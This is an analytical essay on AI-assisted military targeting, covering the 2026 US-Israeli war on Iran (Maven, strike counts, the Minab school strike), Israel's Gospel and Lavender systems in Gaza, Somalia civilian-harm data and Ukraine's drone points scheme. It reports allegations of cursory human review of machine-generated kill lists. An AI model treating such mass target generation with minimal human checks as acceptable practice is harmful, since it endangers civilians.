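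Acting faster than the enemy can adjust works in air combat, and it can work for whole armies when the enemy depends on central coordination and has little time to recover. This speed becomes a strategic advantage if the war ends before the enemy recovers. The advantage probably shrinks with every month against a government that can survive the first attacks, give up territory to gain time, or keep fighting with small independent groups.

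Better understanding helps at every level and matters most in strategy, where mistakes take longest to show. This claim is the hardest to test, because people can always say afterward that the winner understood more. A fair test needs a forecast, written beforehand, of how the enemy will respond and by when. An AI aid that made those forecasts more accurate would improve orientation, even if the staff issued no more orders than before.

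## The 2026 Iran war: fast targeting and the war's aims

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, President Trump forecast a war of four to five weeks, according to the Associated Press report *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026). The main American bombing campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days, close to his forecast. But in early December the war still had no settlement, and Iran was still attacking tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the fighting.

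US forces had the Maven Smart System from the first day of the war and struck targets very quickly. The war is therefore the closest thing yet to a full-scale trial of using AI-assisted targeting to pursue large political aims.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, published running totals of targets struck. The total passed 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, and CENTCOM put it above 1,250 for the first 48 hours (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed more than 11,000 on March 28, and CENTCOM reported more than 13,000 on April 6. O'Connor dates the 13,000 figure to the one-month mark, about a week too early.

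These totals average roughly 625 targets a day for the first two days, 360 a day for the next four weeks and 220 a day for the last nine days. The pace may have slowed because the staff struck the most accessible targets first. Commanders may also have been saving munitions or leaving room for talks.

On April 8, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 4,000 of the more than 13,000 targets hit were dynamic, meaning that US forces engaged them in real time (Shafaq News, *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran*, 2026). The strikes hit 1,500 air defense sites, 450 stores of ballistic missiles and 800 stores of drones. Speed matters most for dynamic targets, which made up less than a third of the total. Many of the other 9,000 were presumably buildings and bunkers, which a slower staff could have struck later.

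On March 11, the twelfth day, Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target. In Jack Shanahan's experience, someone always starts asking for more targets at about the two-week point. Going by the average pace, US forces struck more than half of the 13,000 targets after Trump said this. By late May the Pentagon had drawn up another list, but EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) reported that most of the targets on it, such as underground facilities and dispersed mobile launchers, would be much harder to find and destroy.

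The best-known remark about running out of targets came in July, after a separate two-week bombing campaign around the Strait of Hormuz. According to two sources in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper reported that the designated targets "had been mostly exhausted" and saw no point in continuing.

O'Connor presents this as a statement about Iran as a whole, but Cooper seems to have meant only the targets of the Hormuz campaign. Cooper also said that US forces had left 20 percent of the targets designated for Epic Fury unstruck. If the 13,000 were the other 80 percent, the full list had about 16,000 targets, and some 3,000 remained. Cooper said a possible next step was to return to major combat and strike the rest.

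### What Maven and other software contributed

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, is one of the fuller public accounts of AI use in the war. Maven identified and ranked targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude inside it as an extra layer of reasoning. Lattice, from the defense company Anduril, merged sensor data. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration stated in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran.

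AI also helped with tasks other than choosing targets, and threat warnings are a strong example of the gains in speed that its supporters promise. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get these warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

Much less is known about the targeting itself. The public accounts don't give how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, how many were already on analysts' lists before the war, or how often officers rejected a recommendation. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether the software found targets that people would have missed or mostly got known ones approved sooner. Former officials told O'Connor that the people using the systems may have been unable to keep up with them.

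### The declared aims in early December

In *As officials again say Iran war could soon end*, Price (2026) found in June that the administration's list of aims had grown and shifted during the war, although the administration called its aims clear and unchanging. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz could not have been an original aim, because ships were using it freely before the war.

| Subject | Officials' words | Position in early December 2026 |
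|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | Trump said in May that the enriched uranium would be recovered and "DESTROYED" | Uranium not recovered, as far as is known; inspectors still shut out |
| Missiles | "destroy their missiles and raze their missile industry to the ground" | Perhaps half the prewar arsenal left; production continuing |
| Government | "dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus" | The late Supreme Leader's son in power |
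| Strait of Hormuz | Trump in August: "a very functioning strait" | A small part of normal traffic, under attack |

The nuclear aim is the hardest to check. Israel and the United States had already destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. Iran has since not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) back into the bombed sites. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters story from November, describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared just before the June campaign. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

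The agency's estimate of the uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from June 13, 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that nobody can establish how much there is now or where it is. Iran agreed in a June 2026 memorandum with Washington to dilute its highly enriched uranium, but the talks soon lapsed. Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence whether the 2026 war left Iran further from a bomb.

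Official claims about Iran's missile losses are hard to reconcile with later estimates. Trump said in late March that US forces had knocked out 90 percent of Iran's missiles and launchers, and in mid-May that 82 percent of the missiles were gone. In November, US intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), though officials had low confidence in the figure. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026), which draws on the same Wall Street Journal report, describes this as about half the prewar number.

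If so, Iran began with 3,000 to 5,000 missiles, and a loss of 82 percent would have left 540 to 900 in May. At the production rate in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*, Iran would add about 300 by November, for a total of 1,200 at most, which is below even the low end of the intelligence estimate. The 82 percent figure was probably too high, though Iran may also have dug out missiles that the bombing had buried, and the estimates may cover different types.

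Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers in June that Iran's defense industry had suffered "80 to 90% of attrition" and would take years to rebuild. Production of fifty missiles a month is low for a major war, but it shows that the bombing had not destroyed the industry.

Price's August list of declared aims doesn't include replacing Iran's government. The wording in the table comes from CENTCOM, whose mission was narrower. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and his son succeeded him. The strikes achieved their purpose on the first day if it was to remove Ali Khamenei, but they had not achieved it nine months later if it was to get a government that would accept American terms.

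### A navy destroyed and a strait nearly closed

CENTCOM had damaged or destroyed more than 155 Iranian vessels by April 6, but this did not make shipping safe. Trump later called the navy "totally gone", and Rubio said that Iran was left with small craft carrying machine guns, which harass ships and sometimes drop mines. Together with drones and missiles, these craft have frightened off most shipping. Iran found another way to threaten ships, much as the enemy found another way to move its trucks in Builder's river example.

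Before the war, about 138 ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz each day. By December, crossings by ships with their transponders on had fallen to 6 percent of that, or about eight a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reports that the tracking company Vortexa counted more than 26 ships a day carrying oil, fuel or gas in the first part of November. The counts probably differ because many crews switch off their transponders to avoid attack. Vortexa warned that its count might also miss some ships.

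Crossing is dangerous. EconoTimes cites a Washington Institute count of 33 strikes on commercial ships in November, 18 of them on crude oil tankers. Insurance fees had risen to near their wartime highs.

Diplomacy hasn't reopened the strait either. Trump rejected an Iranian proposal in September (Bull, *Negotiations continue after US rejects Iran's latest proposal to open the Strait*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister confirmed indirect talks in early November (CNA, *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*, 2026). On December 4, Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as insisting that the strait would stay closed until Washington met Tehran's demands.

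The United States is applying pressure of its own with a naval blockade of Iranian oil exports, and by August the administration had turned from bombing to economic measures. Iran may yet give way, but if it does, it will be hard to tell how much the spring's bombing contributed and how much the blockade did.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor ranks it among the deadliest American attacks on civilians since 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

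US officials confirmed in several news reports that the United States was involved. The reports list outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI as causes. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its own investigation, so no public finding establishes whether AI played a role, or what role.

How far the software was at fault depends on which of the reported causes is correct. An old database entry that still marked the site as military could have misled a staff working entirely by hand, as happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If someone raised a warning and an officer ignored it, the failure was mainly human, though a rush to get through the target list could have contributed. To blame reliance on AI, investigators would need to show that Maven nominated or ranked the site, and that reviewers accepted the recommendation when they would otherwise have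 checked it. They would also need to know when the site was added to the list. Planners may well have chosen many first-day targets weeks or months earlier, in which case it mattered little how much time staff had on February 28.

The crew of the *Vincennes* had no AI, and investigators blamed mistakes made by overwhelmed people under pressure. A good aid might have helped them. Shanahan's suggestion that software could warn targeting staff when a public map shows a school also seems to apply directly to Minab. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

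Minab also shows how poorly a strike count measures political damage. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day, and a count would record it as a completed task. Iran has since cited American use of AI in accusing the United States of breaking international law, and Minab became part of the argument in Washington about targeting software. In September, witnesses told Congress that requiring a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

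### Success, defeat or too early to tell

Military leaders mostly call the campaign a success. Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. Caine went further in April, saying US and allied forces had destroyed Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. Cooper's weaker claim seems right, because Iran lost most of its air defenses and larger ships, and probably about half its missiles. Caine's claim is hard to accept because Iran has kept hitting tankers and US forces in the region for months.

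Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, reaches the opposite verdict from Cooper. In *The Iran War*, Schmitt (2026) calls the war a "(likely) strategic defeat" and says the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing overall. Both could be right, since Cooper is judging something close to the military end state and Schmitt the political one.

Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of the stated goals. On a strict reading this is fair, because officials promised to destroy Iran's missiles, not halve their number. But it treats a large reduction the same as none, and the difference matters to anyone within range of the missiles. Pakistan Today's *Trump's Iran war goals only partly achieved* (2026) found significant military damage but unresolved nuclear and political goals, which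 seems closer to the evidence.

Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, explain the outcome from Iran's side. They argue that Tehran had a theory of victory, which was to survive, make the war expensive by striking the Gulf states, and use Hormuz to put pressure on the world economy. Its forces prepared for this with the "mosaic defense", a doctrine the Revolutionary Guards set out in 2005 that spreads command among many local units so that they can keep fighting after an attack kills the leaders. While Iran followed this strategy, they write, "Washington pursued a list of targets".

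This explanation is better than most made after the event, because the doctrine predates the war by two decades. It also describes an opponent that doesn't depend on central coordination, the kind against which an advantage in tempo was always likely to fade. Shuker and Milburn add that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had absorbed thousands of Iranian missiles and drones, sent delegations to Tehran to offer condolences for Khamenei.

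Their claim that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace" has held up less well. They published it on July 14, just as the United States was bombing the Hormuz area again, and there has been no peace since. Survival is also a low standard for success, because Iran's government can survive while the country loses its oil income and much of its military industry.

In The Algemeiner's *Was Israel's War With Iran a Success?* (2026), Eado Hecht and Eitan Shamir warn against any early verdict, arguing that a war's effects on a longer political conflict may become clear only after years and that apparent victories and setbacks often reverse. This is a good reason to leave the nuclear question open, but a weaker defense of the bombing campaign's results so far, since Trump promised a short war and the closing of the strait is already doing harm. Trump and Vice President Vance have both acknowledged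 that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

### Aims that bombing could not reach

The disappointing result has at least four possible explanations. The simplest is that air strikes couldn't achieve what Washington wanted. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, Caine told lawmakers that "air power has its limits" and acknowledged that bombing alone was unlikely to achieve all of Trump's aims. Arquilla likewise treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI assisting.

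The nuclear aim supports this explanation best. The uranium is believed to lie under sites bombed in 2025, and experts told the Associated Press that seizing it without Iran's permission would take a large and dangerous deployment of ground troops. Confirming that it is gone would require inspectors. Striking 1,000 targets a day instead of 100 does little to help with either task, so a slower staff would probably have failed to achieve this aim too.

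The explanation works less well for missiles. Bombs can destroy missiles and factories, and they destroyed many. A faster search for mobile launchers could plausibly have turned a small reduction into a large one.

### Iran's hold on shipping

Iran could make insurers and shipowners afraid of the Strait of Hormuz without a strong conventional force. Shuker and Milburn cite two officials familiar with the early planning who said the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait, and could probably have prevented the closure by positioning ships there at the start. The US military had recognized this risk for decades. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said, "It took a while for them to understand how big that risk is."

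On this account, the failure was an error of judgment made before Maven produced its first recommendation. A targeting aid ranks targets, but the most useful step may have been to put ships in the right place before striking anything. A planning aid could have helped if anyone had used it to examine how Iran would respond to an attack and taken the results into account.

Speed did matter in at least one episode. On March 10 US intelligence picked up signs that Iran had begun laying mines in the strait, and Trump told Axios that strikes the same day had destroyed 16 mine-laying boats. If the response had taken three days, Iran might have laid many more mines. But a handful of mines can deter tanker owners from using the strait, so even a very fast response may not reassure them.

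The July campaign was aimed directly at Iran's ability to attack ships. Cooper said two weeks of strikes had degraded that ability significantly, but by November Iran was attacking tankers in waves again. Either the damage was smaller than it seemed or Iran repaired it within a few months. In both cases, the July assessment was a poor guide to Iran's ability to attack ships in the autumn.

### Running short of munitions

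The United States may have had to stop before it had done enough. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) reported depleted stocks of Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles and of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Ynet's Hebrew edition reported that more than 1,200 Patriots had been fired. In July Caine privately warned that a shortage of interceptors could make it harder to protect US forces and allies, which was a reason not to resume the war.

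The tempo of targeting only partly explains the depletion of missile stocks. Even if each of the roughly 1,000 Tomahawks had hit a different target, they would account for only about 8 percent of the 13,000 targets, so most strikes used other weapons. The number of interceptors fired depends on how many missiles and drones Iran launches, not on how many targets Maven recommends, though destroying launchers sooner may have saved interceptors. The case against fast targeting is stronger for the cruise missiles, since rebuilding those stocks could take four years.

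### A focus on strike counts

CENTCOM's fact sheets fit Feldstein's argument that leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress. They give totals for targets struck, vessels hit and combat flights, but no figure for what Iran could still do. Cooper's suggestion of going back to finish the last 20 percent also sounds like a plan to complete a list, although he may have had reasons that the leaked account leaves out.

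There is also evidence against this view. In July Cooper judged that more bombing around Hormuz would achieve little and recommended stopping, and Trump stopped. An official who cared only about the number of strikes would have looked for more targets. CNN reported that officials had presented Trump with options for escalation for months and debated them at length, so leaders still had time to think despite the fast targeting, at least by the summer. A headquarters can also give the press strike counts while using better measures in private.

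Full support for Feldstein's claim would require evidence that US forces made some strikes mainly to keep the count up, or that leaders passed over better options because the count looked good. The public evidence so far shows officials boasting about the count, which is weaker support.

### The war that nobody can observe

All four explanations predict roughly what happened, a very large number of successful strikes and several unmet aims. The result still counts against the simplest version of "speed wins", because striking thousands of targets quickly was not enough to secure aims like these, even for a force with control of the air.

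Judging whether the fast targeting helped or hurt requires imagining the same war with a slower staff. If the staff had managed 100 targets a day, or 3,800 in 38 days, Iran's launchers might have survived longer. More missiles would then have hit Gulf cities and American bases, and the interceptors would have run out sooner. Or planners forced to choose might have picked the 3,800 most important targets, taken more care over each and kept more munitions for later. Iran might also have closed the strait and kept its uranium whatever the pace, and the war's outcome would have been much the same.

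A fourth possibility is that there would have been no war, if leaders attacked partly because they believed a huge opening strike would settle the conflict within weeks. Nobody has shown that Trump reasoned this way.

The explanations also overlap, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A government that has just lost its leader and had 1,000 targets hit in a day may conclude that it is fighting to survive and has little to lose by closing the strait. In that case, Iran's hold on shipping was the immediate problem, but the scale of the opening attack was part of the reason Iran used that hold. If the Navy had already been guarding the strait, the same attack might have done much less harm to the war's aims.

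## Gaza, Somalia, Ukraine and Vietnam: what higher output brought

Four other campaigns allow some comparison with the Iran war, where we can't observe what a slower staff would have achieved. In Gaza and Somalia, militaries began using AI partway through a long conflict, so figures exist from before and after. Ukraine uses fast targeting in a war in which killing enemy soldiers is itself an aim. In Vietnam, American commanders pursued a high body count without AI.

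### Vietnam: the body count

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, had worked at Ford and brought its management methods to the Pentagon. The Vietnam War offered few good numbers to manage by, because there was no front line to push forward and the enemy could return to a village as soon as the Americans left. The number of enemy dead, or body count, therefore seemed a better measure of progress than territory, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025).

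General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. If reaching that point would force North Vietnam to give up, counting enemy deaths was a reasonable way to measure effectiveness.

The numbers were unreliable because units exaggerated enemy deaths and understated their own losses to please their superiors. In Operation Speedy Express, which ended in 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported almost 10,900 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. Many of the dead were civilians, though surviving fighters may also have carried some rifles away.

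Even an honest body count would have misled the Americans. Roughly 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam each year. Its forces also started most of the fights, so they could cut their losses by fighting less for a while. The count also could not show how many more deaths North Vietnam's leaders would accept. They accepted far more than Washington expected, and their army took Saigon in 1975.

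General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of the American commanders he surveyed about Vietnam thought body count was an effective measure of success. Officers had kept reporting body counts anyway, which suggests that a bad measure can stay in use for years after the people who supply it stop believing in it.

Gallitelli sees some use for military statistics. He cites a study of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which found that force ratios and casualty estimates help explain who wins a battle. The mistake in Vietnam was to assume that numbers useful for judging battles were also useful for judging the war.

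### Gaza: how the target list grew

The Israeli military, or IDF, uses a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to find buildings and other physical targets. It combines data from many sources and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for links to an armed group. Another system, Lavender, covers people. Officers who used it say it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The IDF calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

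The drive for more targets began before the war. In 2019 Aviv Kochavi, then Israel's chief of staff, set up a division to produce targets with the help of AI. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, quotes him as saying that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new "machine" produced 100 a day in 2021. That would be 730 times faster. But Nadibaidze and colleagues report that in December 2022 Kochavi said the division found as many targets in a month as the army once did in a year, which is only 12 times faster.

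The Israeli academic Tal Mimran gave an estimate between these two in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Twenty officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, at least 50 times faster. The three figures probably rest on different definitions of a target, and none shows the share of suggestions that analysts rejected.

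The number of targets struck grew much less. +972 Magazine collected the totals for five Israeli campaigns in Gaza, and dividing each total by the campaign's length gives a daily rate.

| Start of campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
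| 2023, to November 10 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The IDF first used Gospel in an operation in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets a day that year than in 2012. A larger supply of targets alone evidently didn't make the air force strike faster. The daily rate jumped in 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7 and the Israeli government chose a much larger aim.

Software probably mattered more to how long the bombing could continue, because it removed one crude reason to stop, a lack of targets. Intelligence officers recalled that when the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day, it ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and 10 days in 2021. In 2023 it had not run out after nearly two months. That October, The Jerusalem Post quoted an Israeli colonel as saying that AI now let the military assemble new targets faster than it attacked them.

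But Gospel was already in use in 2021, when the target list did run out. Commanders also had to decide that a junior fighter's home was worth bombing, and in earlier wars they had mostly reserved such strikes for senior figures. Once they made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, they needed AI to compile a list of tens of thousands of people, which analysts could not have done by hand.

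### Lavender and the alleged 20-second checks

The most serious allegations come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the AI system Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers use the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

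At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking each person's sex would have caught few of these errors.

Lavender's error rate probably didn't stay the same, because the size of its list changed. A senior officer called B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept shouting for more. Lowering the threshold added police officers and civil defense workers to the list, who B. said posed little danger to soldiers. Another officer called the low-ranking fighters "garbage targets". The officers also said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

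If B.'s account is accurate, it is the best evidence so far for the critics' claim that people work towards whatever they are scored on. B. describes people lowering their standard to keep up a count, which nobody has shown for Iran, and the value of each target falling as the list grew. But the account is anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the claims.

The Israeli military calls reports that AI selects targets autonomously, or that the tools are used unlawfully, "completely false" (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026). It says that inclusion in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. It also says that an analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion from Gospel, and an authorized officer must approve the target. A commander then decides on each strike after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. According to the IDF, these tools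 reduce errors.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which weighs the two accounts, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's reply gives no figures for review times or rejected suggestions, which would help settle the dispute.

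### Looser rules or faster software

Many civilians would have died in Gaza even without Lavender. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* reports that the military greatly expanded the range of targets it would strike pre-emptively, raised the number of civilians officers could endanger in each attack, and removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in total.

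RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* attributes most of the responsibility to these choices. It says that Israeli forces know a great deal about each target before striking, including the expected casualties, and that military lawyers approve each one. On this view, people knowingly accepted the deaths. This is hard to reconcile with officers' statements that they checked little more than a target's sex. Both accounts could be true of different strikes, and in both, commanders set the rules.

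The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report carried by NZ Herald, that its tools had, "if anything", minimized collateral damage. Total harm could still have risen with the number of strikes, and it also depended on how commanders used the tools' accuracy. IEMed (2025), a yearbook article from a Barcelona institute, notes that a high threshold for identifying a target would reduce mistaken deaths, and concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it.

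### What became of Israel's aims

Israel's stated aim was to eradicate Hamas, and it also wanted to free the roughly 240 hostages. In the first five days of the war, about half of the 2,687 targets it bombed were what the army called "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One said the same method had failed in 2021 because Hamas's leaders didn't care about the buildings or the people in them. The strikes counted toward the total whether or not they affected Hamas.

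By late November 2023, after striking more than 15,000 targets, the Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants, or 3 to 10 percent of the 30,000 members it thought Hamas had. This suggests that the number of targets struck was a poor guide to how close Hamas was to destruction, although militant deaths are not a fair measure of the whole campaign because some of the targets were tunnels and weapons stores.

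Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks of the Gaza war, more than in the next eight months combined, but the war lasted two years. Israel killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, but Hamas had not disarmed when the ceasefire began in October 2025. Most of the hostages who returned alive did so under negotiated deals, the last of them after that ceasefire began.

In the October 2026 version of its reply about its targeting tools, the IDF still describes Hamas as an adversary that "maintains tens of thousands of militants". That sentence may be left over from 2024, so it is weak evidence for Hamas's present size, but a military that had eradicated its enemy would probably have changed it. Israel has greatly weakened Hamas, with an enormous loss of civilian life, but has not achieved the result its leaders promised.

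### Somalia before and after Maven

The United States has bombed al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group in Somalia, for well over a decade. In December 2017 it introduced Project Maven's software at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. This early version, which picked out objects in drone video, was much more limited than the Maven Smart System.

In November 2026, the news site The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published a comparison of the two years on either side of that date. The comparison covers all alleged US strikes because the number that used Maven is classified (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results.

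| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average toll per strike.

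Only the higher toll per strike would suggest worse targeting, and the evidence for it is thin. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine incidents, so few that a change from 1 in 7 to slightly more than 1 in 5 could easily be chance.

The Intercept (2020) reported that the rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. It happened nine months before Maven arrived, so the study's "before" period includes 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would give a cleaner estimate, though with even fewer strikes. Over roughly the same time, officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private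 contractors.

The death counts are uncertain too. The study's two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The page covers strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, so the study presumably includes some with weaker evidence of American involvement. In 2019 US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day, Amnesty International reported 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes.

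Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, says there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to the advocates, but it doesn't show that Maven increased harm. The article also says that AI's role is nearly impossible to measure as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

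A 2019 strike in Syria shows how the software could contribute to a death. During the raid on the Islamic State's leader, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, lost an arm and said the attack killed his two friends, who were farm laborers like him. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven's detection of a vehicle may have been correct, but someone still had to determine who was in it.

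The United States was still bombing al-Shabaab in December 2026, nine years after Maven arrived. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) counts 106 acknowledged strikes so far in 2026. The highest annual total in Trump's first term was 63, in 2019, according to Common Dreams. Al-Shabaab might have taken more of the country without the strikes, but the campaign has not achieved its aim of ending the group's threat.

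The results of the smaller campaign against the Islamic State's branch in Somalia are harder to judge. New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* asks whether six months without a declared strike means the operation succeeded, and whether the official numbers can be trusted. If the group is beaten, zero strikes is the best possible outcome, but a throughput measure would give it the lowest score. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, so outsiders have little to judge the campaign by except the number of strikes.

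### Ukraine: points for confirmed hits

Ukraine is the best case for high output. A Ukrainian scout who spots a Russian gun can enter its position in an Android app called Kropyva, which sends it to the nearest artillery battery and helps calculate the shot. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite reports that 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use it. Another system, Griselda, collects intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked databases, and passes it on in 28 seconds. This speed matters because a gun can move soon after firing.

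It is less clear how much of this is AI. One expert described some of the Ukrainian systems as "traditional software", and there is little public information on how often units use the Delta battle map or with what results. Ukraine is therefore stronger evidence for fast targeting than for AI recommendations.

Since 2024 Ukraine has also rewarded drone units with points. A unit submits video of a hit, officials confirm it, and the unit exchanges its points for more drones and other equipment through an online market. In 2025 destroying a tank earned 40 points, while killing an infantryman had originally earned two.

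The government later raised the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six and then, in the autumn of 2025, to 12. A tank was then worth only about three soldiers. Russia had largely stopped attacking in armored columns and was sending small groups forward on foot or on motorcycles, so stopping infantry had become more important for holding the line. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said that the number of Russians killed doubled within a month of the rise to six points.

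More Russian assaults, more drones, or pilots taking more care to film their kills could explain part of that doubling. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts an increase, and in this case the government wanted the extra effort to go into what earns points. The points also set priorities, which Denzel found missing from AI-written plans, and officials can revise the points when the enemy changes its methods.

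A scheme like this still favors results that a camera can confirm. A pilot who keeps Russian trucks off a road by watching it may do more for the defense than one who destroys a damaged truck, but has less video evidence of the result. In 2025 the government extended the scheme to reconnaissance, artillery and supply runs, which should reduce this bias.

Killing Russian soldiers is close to Ukraine's strategic aim because Ukraine hopes to make Russia's losses too heavy for it to continue the invasion. In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defense minister, set a goal of killing 50,000 a month. If Russia could recruit 35,000 a month, meeting that goal would shrink its army by 15,000 a month, before counting the wounded. But if Russia raised recruitment to 50,000, the same number of deaths would no longer shrink its army.

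Ukraine is seeking the same crossover point that Westmoreland sought in Vietnam, where the enemy loses soldiers faster than it can replace them. Ukraine has better evidence for its count, since video is harder to fake than a number in a report. It also doesn't need attrition to achieve as much as the United States did, because it can achieve much of its aim by surviving. But Ukraine can't tell from video how many losses the Russian government will accept, just as the United States couldn't tell from the body count how many North Vietnam would accept.

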